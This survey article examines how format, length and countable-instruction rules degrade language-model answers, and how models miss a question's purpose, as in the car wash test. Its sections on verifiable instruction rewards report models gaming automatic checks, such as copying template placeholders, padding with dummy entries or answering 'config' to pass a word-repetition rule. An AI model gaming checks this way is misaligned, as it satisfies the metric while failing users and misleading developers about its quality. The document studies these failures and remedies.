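A shorter answer can be just as informative, so the researchers also counted claims. For eight of the questions, GPT-4o listed the separate claims in each unrestricted answer from three of the models, then checked whether the restricted answer contained the same claims in any wording. On average, the restricted answers kept 49.8% of the claims.

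That figure probably overstates the damage. Two unrestricted answers to the same question would also mention different facts, and the count doesn't include that comparison. Mistral's results suggest this variation could be large. When the rule banned lists, Mistral's answers were slightly longer than before and one judge rated them slightly more comprehensive, yet they contained only 59% of the original claims.

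The human ratings are better evidence. Ten evaluators with graduate-level scientific education compared 960 pairs of answers without knowing which answer was restricted or what the rules were. They rated the restricted answers 17% less comprehensive for Mistral, 27% for Llama and 47% for Qwen-2.5, close to the automatic scores. Ratings for information fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as ratings for conciseness and readability, so the evaluators were not just objecting to clumsy prose.

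Rules that a business might use had similar effects. When the researchers told Qwen-2.5 not to open with a phrase like "Certainly!" or "Great question!", its answers shrank from 448 words to 113. Asking for a strictly professional tone lowered comprehensiveness by 20%, and asking for plain language lowered it by 50%. Part of the second loss was intended, since the rule told the model to avoid technical terms.

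### Planning or inability?

To test whether these models can write at length without commas, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tried *two-pass generation* on ten questions, with bans on commas and on "the". The model first answered freely, then rewrote its answer to fit the rule.

| Length kept, compared with the unrestricted answer | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule given with the question | 49% | 52% | 13% |
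| Free answer, then a rewrite | 96% | 91% | 59% |

In one case, Qwen explained vaccines in 402 words without a format rule and in 55 words when it had to avoid "the". When it rewrote the longer answer, it avoided the word, kept all seven numbered steps, and used 323 words.

The models could therefore write long answers that obeyed the rule. The researchers conclude that the fault lies in planning, with the rule pushing the model towards a short kind of answer from the start. Llama's opening words fit this conclusion, since it began with a bold heading when there was no ban but with a plain sentence starting "Gradient descent is a way to find" when there was one.

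The experiment has two weaknesses. The rewriting prompt also told the model to stay comprehensive, and the one-pass prompt did not, so some of the recovery may come from that request. The researchers also measured recovery by counting words rather than claims. Inability does explain part of Qwen's result, because even its rewrites kept only 40% of the length when commas were banned.

The differences between the rules also support the planning explanation. Banning semicolons, which most answers don't need, lowered Llama's score by 26% with GPT-4o as judge, while banning lists, which Llama used heavily, lowered it by only 17%. Adding the list ban to the comma ban improved the results for all three models studied in detail. This is likely because the list ban came with an instruction to write "flowing prose paragraphs", which suggests an answer several paragraphs long. The comma ban alone had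 no such instruction.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues blame *instruction tuning*, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In the same test on *base models*, which have not had this training, the rules lowered Llama's score by 8% and Mistral's by 11%, but raised Qwen's by 7%.

The contrast between base and tuned models is convincing for Qwen, which went from a gain of 7% to a loss of 48%, but weaker for the others. Banning "the" caused a loss of 23% in the base Llama and 24% in the tuned one, and a slightly larger loss in the base Mistral than in the tuned version. Base models also have less training in following instructions, so they may have ignored some of the rules. The researchers published compliance rates only for two tuned models.

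### Rules that the answer already met

A model may perform worse under a rule because the rule makes the task harder. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, tried to exclude this explanation by using only rules that the model had already satisfied. They took a correct answer from the model, described five of its features, such as its method, its tone or a word it contained, and asked the model to solve the same problem again with those features as requirements.

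A model's SustainScore is the share of problems it still solves. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of 21 models, scored 91.4% on average across mathematics, programming and questions that combine several facts. GLM-Z1-32B kept only 38.2% of its correct programs.

Some of this loss is unrelated to the rules. The researchers also tested six models on mathematics problems reworded to the same length as the versions with rules, but without added requirements. The models kept an average of 94.6% of their correct answers on the reworded problems and 89.4% on the ones with rules. About half the loss in mathematics therefore occurred without any rule, probably because a model that solves a problem once doesn't solve it every time. The other half is harder to dismiss, because the model had already produced an answer that met every requirement.

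### The format tax

Many programs that use language models need answers in a fixed layout. The most common is JSON, in which each piece of information has a label, such as "reasoning" or "answer", so that software can find it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, define the cost of such a requirement as

format tax = performance in free form − performance in the required format.

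A positive tax means that the format made the model worse. Developers had often blamed *constrained decoding*, a technique that forces a model to produce valid output:

1. The model gives each possible next token a probability.
2. Separate software works out which tokens the format allows at that point.
3. It sets the probability of all the others to zero and scales up the rest.
4. The model picks one of the remaining tokens, and the process repeats.

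For example, if a JSON answer must start with a curly bracket, the software blocks "Sure" as a first word.

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested models with a free-form prompt, with a prompt that requested a format, and with the same request plus constrained decoding. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, and the tasks were competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. They counted a correct answer even if its format was wrong. These are the averages for six open models:

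| Condition | Correct answers | Answers in a valid format |
|---|---|---|
| Free form | 61.5% | not applicable |
| Format requested | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Format requested and enforced | 55.7% | 92.2% |

Requesting the format in the prompt lowered performance by 4.2 percentage points, and enforcing it with software that blocks tokens lowered it by another 1.6. Most of the loss therefore came from the prompt's wording.

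Results varied widely between models:

| Model | Average change when requested | Average change when also enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (open) | −6.6 points | −8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B (open) | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Nemotron3-Nano (open) | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| OLMo3-7B (open) | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B (open) | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| OLMo3.1-32B (open) | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5-nano (closed) | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano (closed) | +2.5 | −15.9 |
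| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | +1.2 | +1.6, JSON only |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (closed) | +2.5 | +4.3, JSON only |

The three newer closed models lost nothing on average when the prompt only requested a format. GPT-5.4-nano did badly when software enforced a format other than JSON. When the software enforced XML, the model's mathematics score fell from 88.9% to 29.5%, partly because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained it mainly on JSON.

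Qwen3-8B's score on a writing test also fell by 13.7 points when the model had to use LaTeX, a markup language for documents. The score was still 10.1 points lower after the researchers removed the markup, so most of the loss was in the prose itself.

As with the comma ban, formatted answers tended to be shorter than free-form ones, by a median of 162 tokens. Length matters for reasoning because a model does much of its working in the text it writes. Correct answers most often became incorrect where the format had changed the length most, whether it made the answer longer or shorter.

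### Spare capacity

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that how much a format rule harms an answer depends on how much capacity the model has left after the task. On this account, the rule does no harm on an easy problem, but near the limit of the model's ability it uses capacity that the reasoning needs. When a problem is far too hard, the rule makes no difference because the model would fail anyway.

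Fan tested four models on 100 of the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark. The 1,774-character JSON prompt called for the known values, the approach, each step and a verification. A control prompt called for the same details in ordinary prose.

| Model | Brief free-form prompt | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
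| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not given | 44.0% |

On easy school-level problems, JSON changed no model's score by more than four points.

Haiku's collapse appears to contradict Lee and colleagues, who found no loss for the same model. But Fan had limited answers to 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON answers hit that limit. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Haiku scored 84.0%, less than five points below its free-form result. Lee and colleagues also used simple layouts, and when Fan used one with a single field for reasoning, Haiku scored 90.3%, slightly above its free-form score in that batch. The two papers' results for Haiku therefore agree when the format is simple and the model has room to finish.

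GPT-4o-mini is better evidence for the spare-capacity account. None of its answers hit the limit, and a larger allowance barely helped.

Fan also tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 133 problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for schools. Its score fell from 96.2% in free form to 91.0% in JSON. Ten problems were correct only in free form and three only in JSON, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.092). The score also fell by four points on graduate-level science, which makes a small real effect more plausible. The combined result was statistically significant, but Fan decided to pool the two tests only after seeing the data. This evidence is too weak to show that format rules make frontier models less accurate, but it is a reason not to assume that they have no effect.

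When Fan later reran Sonnet 4.6 with the detailed JSON prompt, it scored 60% and 63%, compared with 93% in the original batch. Its scores with other prompts stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how Anthropic was serving the model and keeps the original figure. That may be right, but the rerun is harder to reconcile with the account, because Sonnet is the main example of a model with capacity to spare and here it looks much like Haiku.

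### Does constrained decoding do harm?

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) defend the technique in *Constrained Decoding*. They argue that many earlier comparisons changed the prompt and the decoding together, and they give a proof that blocking invalid tokens can't lower accuracy if everything else stays the same.

Suppose a model has finished its reasoning and must now write a whole number. It would write "28", the correct answer, with probability 60%, "$28" with probability 30% and "27" with probability 10%. Constrained decoding blocks "$28", because a dollar sign isn't part of a number. The other two share the remaining 70%, so the probability of "28" rises to 60/70, or about 86%. In general, the new probability of the correct answer is

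*P*(correct) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the product, over each step towards the correct answer, of the probability that the model gave to permitted tokens. Since *Z* is never more than 1, the result can't be lower than before.

The proof assumes that the format permits the correct answer, an assumption that would fail here if the answer were 28.5. It also assumes that the format doesn't change the reasoning, and that "$28" is marked wrong. Under more lenient marking that accepted "$28", constrained decoding would have lowered accuracy from 90% to 86%.

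This difference in marking explains much of the apparent conflict between Lee and colleagues, who accepted correct answers in the wrong format, and Nguyen and colleagues, who did not. In the second group's tests, Gemma2-9B scored 0% on school mathematics when they only asked for JSON, and 86.7% when they enforced the format and required a whole number. Almost none of its earlier answers had counted as valid JSON, and even correct JSON failed if it was inside the markers that usually surround computer code. Enforcing the format helps a program that can't read such answers, but the higher score doesn't reflect better reasoning.

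Enforcing the format alone made little difference to models that already followed it. Rules that limited which answers were possible helped more. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names, and requiring exactly four letters raised Llama3-8B's score from 53.6% to 71.0%. One model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya", and the rule made it add the missing letter.

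In other tests, enforcing a format reduced accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports nearly the reverse of the format-tax result. Asking for JSON changed the accuracy of three models by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. In *STAGE* (2026), a test of turning documents into JSON, enforcement raised the share of Qwen3-4B's outputs that fitted the required structure from 92.1% to 95.2%, but lowered the share that exactly matched the reference answer from 38.4% to 34.3%.

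Part of the disagreement may come from when the model stops writing. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that a format's rules determine where an answer ends as well as which tokens it may contain. Constrained decoding can therefore cut off an explanation that the model would otherwise have written from the same prompt. How much constrained decoding harms an answer depends on the model, the layout, and whether the rules leave room for working.

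### Why the loss is easy to miss

The answers in these experiments usually pass format checks that a program can run quickly, such as whether an answer contains a comma or is valid JSON. Qi and colleagues gave eight models mathematics problems that the models had solved before, but now required up to 16 particular words in the solutions. The models included the words about 94% of the time but solved only 84% of the problems.

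A judge who reads each answer separately can miss the loss too. When GPT-4o-mini scored Llama-3.1-8B's answers one at a time, the average measured drop in quality was 3.5%, compared with 23.4% when it saw both versions together. For the ban on lists, separate scoring showed no drop, but side-by-side scoring showed a drop of 12.9%.

Each sentence in the 55-word explanation of vaccines is clear and accurate, and a reader can't tell from it that the same model could have written seven detailed steps. A judge who sees only the short answer has to think of the missing material unprompted, but can see it when given both answers.

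However, the gap is partly due to differences in what the judges were asked. The separate score also covered clarity, which a short answer can easily achieve, while the side-by-side judge had instructions to use the whole scale and look for examples and "structured explanation". Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues didn't test how much of the gap would remain if both judges had the same instructions.

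### A literal reading or a side effect?

The short answer without commas seems to meet all three conditions for a literal-interpretation error. It follows the wording of the request, since it explains the topic and has no commas. It defeats the purpose if the user wanted a full explanation. The model could probably have inferred that purpose, because it gives a full explanation when commas are allowed.

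The lost content looks like a side effect of how the rule changes the start of the model's answer. The model hasn't read the ban too strictly, because no reading of "Do not use any commas" means "be brief". A shorter answer isn't always worse for the user, since someone who bans greetings and pleasantries may be glad of 113 words instead of 448.

Wrong answers in JSON fit the definition of a literal-interpretation error less well. A developer who asks for the solution to an equation in JSON has asked for a correct solution, so an incorrect one doesn't fit the wording. These errors are closer to execution mistakes. GPT-5.4-nano's placeholders follow the required format, but they also fail the request because "Proceed to solve" isn't a solution.

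Sometimes the developer's format rule causes the error. When Fan asked GPT-4o for JSON containing only the final answer, the model's score on hard mathematics fell from 56% to 17%. The model followed the instruction as anyone would understand it, but the instruction left no place to work through the problem.

### Answer first, format second

The most reliable remedy is to let the model finish reasoning before it has to follow the format. Lee and colleagues had open models answer freely, then convert their answers to the required format in a second step. Compared with answering directly in the format, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and significantly reduced it in two. It also recovered more than half of Qwen3-8B's loss on the writing test.

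Many current models can reason privately before their visible answer, which has a similar effect. In the same comparison, this reasoning improved 43 combinations but worsened 11, and it didn't help with writing. With it switched on, Claude Opus 4.7's AIME score in JSON rose from 91.0% to 94.7%.

A second step roughly doubles the amount of text the model has to produce, but some versions add less. Fan put both stages into one prompt, telling the model to think first and then format, which recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. Nguyen and colleagues let the model reason freely and switched on constrained decoding only for the final answer, which added fewer than 15 tokens. On the four-letter task, Llama3-8B scored 71.0% this way, compared with 2.0% when it had to reason inside the JSON.

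If a model must put everything into one structured answer, the order of the fields matters. *Prove What You Can* (2026) describes a system for logic problems in which each part of the JSON begins with a free-text reasoning field, so the model writes its working before giving a verdict. The system's accuracy was within 0.1 points of ordinary step-by-step answers on one dataset and slightly higher on the others.

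## Length limits and rewards for countable instructions

Software can count the words in an answer instantly, but the language model writing it has no built-in word counter. The model produces tokens, which can be parts of words, so one 200-word answer might take 230 tokens and another 300. It has to estimate how many words it has written from the text so far.

Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, gave 11 models sentences of up to ten words, or ten characters in Chinese, and asked how long each was. The models were nearly always right about sentences of one or two words, but their accuracy averaged below 20% at ten words. The test may exaggerate the weakness, because the question was "How many tokens are in the sentence above?" and a model that took "tokens" in its technical sense would have given a different number.

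Suppose an editor asks for a 200-word summary of an accident report. A 260-word summary is closer to a slip than to a literal-interpretation error, because no defensible reading of "200 words" includes 260. The model might instead meet the length but defeat the purpose of the summary. It might run out of material after 140 words and add remarks about the importance of safety to fill the rest, or it might reach exactly 200 words by leaving out the cause of the accident and keeping the weather.

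Cutting is harder to judge than padding, because an editor who sets a length limit accepts that some content will be lost. Cutting is an error only if the model drops what the editor needed and keeps something less important.

### Measuring missed lengths

*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on requests for 16 to 8,192 words. The 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, involved answering questions, summarising long texts, reasoning and creative writing. Each task came with ten target lengths and three kinds of limit ("equal to", "at most" and "at least"), making 10,800 requests. The researchers counted characters instead of words in Chinese.

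If *L* is the length produced and *c* the length asked for, the deviation is *D* = (*L* − *c*)/*c*. The score for an exact-length request is

100 × *e*^(5*D*) if the answer is too short, and 100 × *e*^(−2*D*) otherwise.

With a target of 200 words, a 220-word answer scores 82, a 180-word answer scores 61, and a 100-word answer scores 8. The formula penalizes short answers more because a user can delete surplus words.

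On exact lengths, 23 of the 26 models had average scores below 60, roughly what a model would get if every answer were a tenth too short. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with 75.4. Looser limits were easier, and 19 models scored above 90 on "at most" instructions. For targets of 4,096 words or more, no model consistently scored above 40 on exact length. At 8,192 words, models gave up in more than 10% of cases on average, for example by stopping early or refusing.

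The researchers also asked the models to state the length of their own answers. GLM-4-9B-Chat tended to report the number in the request, regardless of how much it had written. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes drafted an answer in its private reasoning, counted the words and rewrote it, which helped with short targets but not with long ones.

LIFEBench measures only length. A one-sentence answer satisfies "at most 8,192 words", and 200 words of filler satisfy "equal to 200", so a good score doesn't rule out padding or cutting. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and an agent that can run a word counter can check its length instead of estimating it. A newer version of the test, in *Length Value Model* (2026), sets limits in tokens, which determine more directly how much computation a response takes. Its scores are not comparable with the original ones.

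### Counting down to an exact length

Xie and Lee found a way to make a model count as it writes. Their prompt tells the model to put a number before every word, starting at the target length and going down by one, so it never has to count more than one word at a time. A five-word answer comes out as "5 Hello, 4 world! 3 How's 2 everything? 1 Great. 0", with each number in angle brackets, and a program then removes the numbers.

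When the task was to write any coherent English text of a set length between 1 and 1,000 words, GPT-4.1 hit the exact length 1.9% of the time without the countdown and 94.2% with it. On LIFEBench's exact-length requests, many of which are for much longer texts, the countdown raised its rate from 4.5% to 39.1%.

A countdown encourages padding because the model has to produce a word for every number. Xie and Lee's prompt therefore forbids repeated filler and asks for "fresh, meaningful prose" if the model is running short.

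They write in their abstract that the method preserves quality, but their results are mixed. On 175 length-limited questions based on MT-Bench, a general test of chatbots, GPT-4.1 hit the exact length 74.9% of the time with the countdown, up from 9.7%, but its quality score from a model judge fell from 4.84 to 4.06 out of 10. Of the ten models tested both ways, six scored lower on quality with the countdown, one by a trivial amount, and four scored higher. Qwen3-8B hit the exact length more often, but its average error grew from 23 words to 464, so some of its answers must have run far too long.

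Drafting first helped, as it did in the comma experiment. When GPT-4.1 wrote a free draft and then a counted version in the same response, its quality score rose to 5.33, higher than with the plain prompt. It still produced the exact length 66.9% of the time.

### A reward for the right length

Developers can also train a model to hit a length. Some of the researchers behind LIFEBench did this in a later project, which Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, describe. They used reinforcement learning with the reward

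*R* = max(0, 1 − |*L* − *c*|/*c*).

If the request is for 200 words and the model writes 190, the reward is 1 − 10/200 = 0.95. The formula depends only on the requested and actual word counts, so 190 words of filler get the same reward as a useful summary of that length.

LARFT has other parts that limit the damage. It discards answers in which the model gets stuck repeating itself, and it applies a small penalty when the model drifts from its original behaviour. It also trains the model to give the correct word count when shown its own answers.

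The researchers compared LARFT with training on the length reward without the counting exercise. A judge model, DeepSeek-V3, scored the quality of long pieces of writing out of 100:

| Model | Before training | Length reward only | LARFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.5 | 69.5 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.6 | 75.7 | 82.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 48.9 | 48.2 | 54.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9 | 58.9 | 62.4 |

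Quality fell on three of the four models with the length reward only, by as much as four points, and on one model with LARFT, by half a point. Length control improved a great deal: Qwen2.5-7B's LIFEBench score on targets under 4,000 words rose from 53.8 to 80.6. The quality gains may partly reflect length, since the judge also scored breadth and depth, and a model that reaches a long target has more room for both.

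So a reward that ignores quality didn't ruin the summaries here. A model that can already write a decent summary gains nothing by switching to filler, because filler earns the same reward, and the penalty for drifting from its earlier behaviour discourages the switch. The risk is greater when a useless answer can satisfy the rule more easily than a useful one.

### Instructions that a program can check

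A short program can check many instructions, such as a length limit, "use the word X three times", or "answer in capital letters". IFEval, a widely used test from 2023, has 541 prompts built from 25 kinds of instruction like these.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that developers had tuned their models too closely to IFEval's 25 kinds of instruction. Models with as few as two billion parameters were scoring above 80% on IFEval. The researchers built a new test, IFBench, with 300 prompts and 58 other kinds of instruction, such as writing two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50%. Some of the gap between the two tests is probably due to difficulty, because the researchers chose challenging instructions.

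They then used the checking programs as rewards, training models on the IFEval instructions and 29 new ones called IFTrain. A version of Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, improved from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of another model, its score fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

Pyatkin and colleagues noticed that the trained models tended to prioritize the rule over the task. They give the example of a tiramisu recipe that uses no word more than once. Any recipe that follows this rule will be rather strange, but putting the rule first is defensible here because a user who asks for such a recipe may well care more about the rule than the dish.

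In *IFDECORATOR*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe a prompt that asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets and shows the layout with the word "title" in brackets. A model can pass the automatic check by copying this sample. The researchers wrote a set of prompts to catch this and similar shortcuts, such as adding dummy list entries or repeating letters to reach a word count. When they trained a model using only automatic scripts as the reward, it took a shortcut on up to 65.7% of these prompts.

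Training can also shorten answers. When Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain in *LIFT*, the median answer fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and to 18 after 390. By then, 38% of answers had fewer than 30 words and still scored at least 0.8 out of 1.0. Some contained little more than the words the check required.

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) measured how training affected answer quality. They trained three small open models, two of them both with and without private reasoning, for a total of five set-ups. On average, the share of IFBench prompts on which the models obeyed the rules rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while a judge's rating of how well they answered the request fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

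In one case, a user asked what a piece of code does and added that no word should appear more than five times. The original model explained the code clearly in three sentences, which already met the rule, but after training it answered only "config".

On prompts where a model followed the rule both before and after training, its quality score fell by an average of 1.26 points. Following the rules didn't require this loss, since the original models had followed them while giving better answers. Scores fell most for rules about individual words, which were the hardest for the original models to follow.

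### Signs of the same problem in released models

Yoon and colleagues also gave IFBench to leading models, with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges. The models that followed the most rules tended to give the worst answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 for quality on one request for an explanation. When the same request also required exactly five numbers, the model answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which scored 2.00 for quality but received full marks from the checking program.

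Comparing different companies' models can't show that this kind of training caused the difference, because the models differ in many other ways. The OLMo 3 family allows a closer comparison, since its developers released versions from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs, the later version obeyed more rules and gave worse answers. But the training also covered other tasks, so the five controlled set-ups remain the best evidence of cause.

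Yoon and colleagues write that Artificial Analysis and several developers' technical reports measured instruction following only by how often a model obeyed IFBench's rules, so those scores don't show the loss.

"Config" doesn't meet the first condition for a literal-interpretation error when judged against the user's request, because one word is not an explanation. The user would think the model had ignored most of the request. The response fits the definition better when judged against the developer's reward. The developer wanted good answers that used no word more than five times, but the reward measured only the repetition limit.

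### Putting the request back into the reward

One correction is to reward the quality of the answer as well as compliance with the rule. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest adding a *reward model*, which developers train to predict the answers people prefer. Guo and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each answer did what the user wanted, and gave no reward if it didn't. This check cut the rate of shortcuts from 14.5% to 7.6%. A model trained without the check scored 90.0% on IFEval, compared with 87.4% for the best model trained with it, but took shortcuts much more often.

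Yoon and colleagues avoid a separate judge. A good answer *y* to a request *x* with a rule *c* should have a high probability given both, and Bayes' rule splits this into two parts:

log *P*(*y* | *x*, *c*) = log *P*(*c* | *y*, *x*) + log *P*(*y* | *x*) + a constant.

The first term depends on whether the answer obeys the rule, which the checking program tests. The second is how likely the answer is as a response to the request alone, and "Config" is a very unlikely response to a request for an explanation. The usual reward leaves out this second term.

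Simply rewarding likely answers creates a new problem, because repetitive text is easy to predict. The researchers' method, CALIF, rewards a limited range instead:

1. Before training, the original model answers each request once with the rule and once without it.
2. The researchers calculate how likely each answer is, per token, as a response to the request alone. These two figures set the bottom and top of the range.
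3. During training, an answer within the range gets a small bonus if it obeys at least one rule.
4. An answer below the range gets only the ordinary reward for obeying the rules.
5. An answer above the range gets nothing, even if it obeys every rule.

These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B:

| Reward used in training | Prompts with rules obeyed | Quality (1–10) | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
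| No training | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Rules only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Rules plus likelihood, no upper limit | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

CALIF preserved quality but lost about two-thirds of the improvement in obeying rules. Part of that improvement had come from answers like "config", so it was worth less than it appeared. Strengthening the penalty for drifting from the original model worked less well. When the penalty was strong enough to keep quality at 3.98, the model obeyed the rules on only 23.0% of prompts, barely more than before training.

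Yoon and colleagues also tried a larger model as a judge on two of their set-ups. This produced slightly better quality than CALIF but slightly lower obedience. The judge had an advantage on quality because the researchers used the same judging instructions in training and in the final test.

Goldstein and colleagues changed the tasks as well as the reward. In their training set, LIFT-Train, the model writes a document on a given topic. It must follow countable rules and also cover specified content, such as the origins of an ice hockey tournament, so a bare list of the required words receives very little reward. The median answer length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words throughout training, and no answer under 30 words scored well.

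Documents are longer than chat answers, which could explain some of the difference from IFTrain. The researchers also trained on a version with short, unstructured prompts like IFTrain's and again saw no collapse in length, although the topics still differed. The training barely improved performance on unfamiliar countable rules, raising the IFBench score from 27.0% to 27.8%, compared with 43.0% for IFTrain.

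The judge in this system, Gemma-4-31B, was too lenient. Human annotators checked 305 of the cases it had to decide and found that the text failed the requirement in 78. The judge had accepted 45 of those 78.

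## The car wash question and other questions whose purpose is missed

In February 2026, a Mastodon user named Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away. He then asked, "Should I walk or drive?" ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all recommended walking, and the question spread across social media.

A user who walked the 50 metres would arrive at the car wash without the car, and so could not do the errand described in the first sentence of the message. "Walk" is a reasonable answer only to the last sentence, which asks how to cover a short distance.

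### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* describes a larger test by Opper, a company that provides access to many language models through one service. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. When Opper asked each model once, 11 of the 53 chose "drive". When it asked each model ten times, only five chose "drive" every time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 33 never did. The other 15 varied; GPT-5, for example, correctly chose "drive" seven times.

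Some correct answers were given for reasons unrelated to getting the car to the car wash. In the first round, Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive", arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them causes pollution. It made the same argument in all ten repeats but chose "walk".

Many people objected that the question is a trick that would catch humans too. To check, Opper had the data company Rapidata put the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". Since more than a quarter got it wrong, a wrong answer is poor evidence that a model lacks common sense altogether. But these people were picking one of two buttons with nothing at stake, and anyone who actually set out to wash a car would soon notice the mistake. Momentary inattention also can't explain why 33 models failed all ten times.

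Another objection is that the user never says where the car is, so it might already be at the car wash. A newsletter post, *The Car Wash Test*, answers this with Grice's maxims, by which the listener should assume the car is with the user unless the user mentions something unusual. The word "drive" supports this, since the user could hardly drive there if the car were somewhere else.

There are three plausible explanations for the wrong answer:

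- Models have learned from their training text that people walk short distances.
- Models fail to work out a requirement that the user didn't state, which is that the car has to be there.
- Models commit to an answer before doing the reasoning that would correct it.

More than one of these explanations can be true, but they predict different results when a researcher changes the distance, the errand or the instructions.

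### Changing the distance

The distance should make no difference to the answer, because the car has to be at the car wash however far away it is. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, used this fact to test seven open models. They didn't let the models write anything. Instead, they added "Final:" after the question and calculated how strongly each model leaned towards either word:

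*s* = log *P*(walk) − log *P*(drive).

A positive score indicates a preference for walking. The researchers calculated the score for 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres, then did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking a short distance makes sense.

For Qwen3-32B, the score at 10 metres was 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash. The errand therefore had some effect, but "walk" was still about 130 times as probable as "drive" for the car wash. The model still favoured walking there at one kilometre and switched to driving only at two.

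In all seven models, the car wash lowered the score by a roughly constant amount, but the score still fell with distance along much the same curve as for coffee. This is strong evidence for the learned association. It also suggests that the unstated requirement affected the models' answers, though in six of the seven the effect was too small to outweigh a short distance.

The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. But it only slightly favoured walking to a coffee shop just 10 metres away, so it gave the right answer largely because it leaned towards driving in general.

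These scores show which answer a model leans toward before it writes any reasoning. In a separate test with written answers, Li and colleagues gave 14 models 19 everyday scenarios with a misleading detail, such as a short distance, at three strengths. Accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strongest version to 84.3% with the weakest, so the detail still affected the models' answers when they could write freely.

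### Removing the hidden requirement

A user who asks the car wash question wants to know whether to walk or drive, and the model has to infer what the errand requires. This differs from an indirect request like "Can you pass the salt?", which is literally about the listener's ability. Li and colleagues tested this kind of inference with 100 pairs of questions that differ by one or a few words. One pair replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp, which isn't. Human raters had to prefer one option in the first version and the other in the second.

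Pairs are necessary because a model that always recommends driving would pass every question like the car wash one. The researchers therefore measured

*S* = *p*(A) − *p*(R),

where *p*(A) is how often the model chooses the option that meets the requirement when the requirement applies, and *p*(R) is how often it chooses the same option after the edit has removed the requirement. A model that always recommends driving scores zero. The table shows four of the ten models:

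| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 87.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18.4% | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 61.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 41.0 |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 86.7 |

The human figures somewhat overstate how well people did, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the questions. Even so, every model applied requirements that didn't exist more often than it missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a real requirement, but it applied a nonexistent one in nearly a fifth of cases.

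In 16 of the pairs, as in the car wash question, something has to be at the destination. When this requirement applied, the ten models chose correctly 73% of the time on average, compared with at least 92% for every other type of pair. GPT-5.4 did so 47% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models correctly chose to drive 46% of the time on average.

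Stating the requirement helped the models that had been missing it. Across all the pairs, Llama 4 Scout gained 16 percentage points more from a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" than from an irrelevant clause about the couch's fabric. This supports the second explanation, that models often fail to infer the requirement.

### Making the model write down the task

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) investigated which instructions would lead a model to the right answer. The tests used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a distance of 100 metres and 20 trials for each system prompt.

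| System prompt | Answered "drive" |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0% |
| Role and facts about the user's car | 30% |
| Role and STAR | 85% |
| Role, STAR and facts about the car | 95% |
| All of these and further background | 100% |

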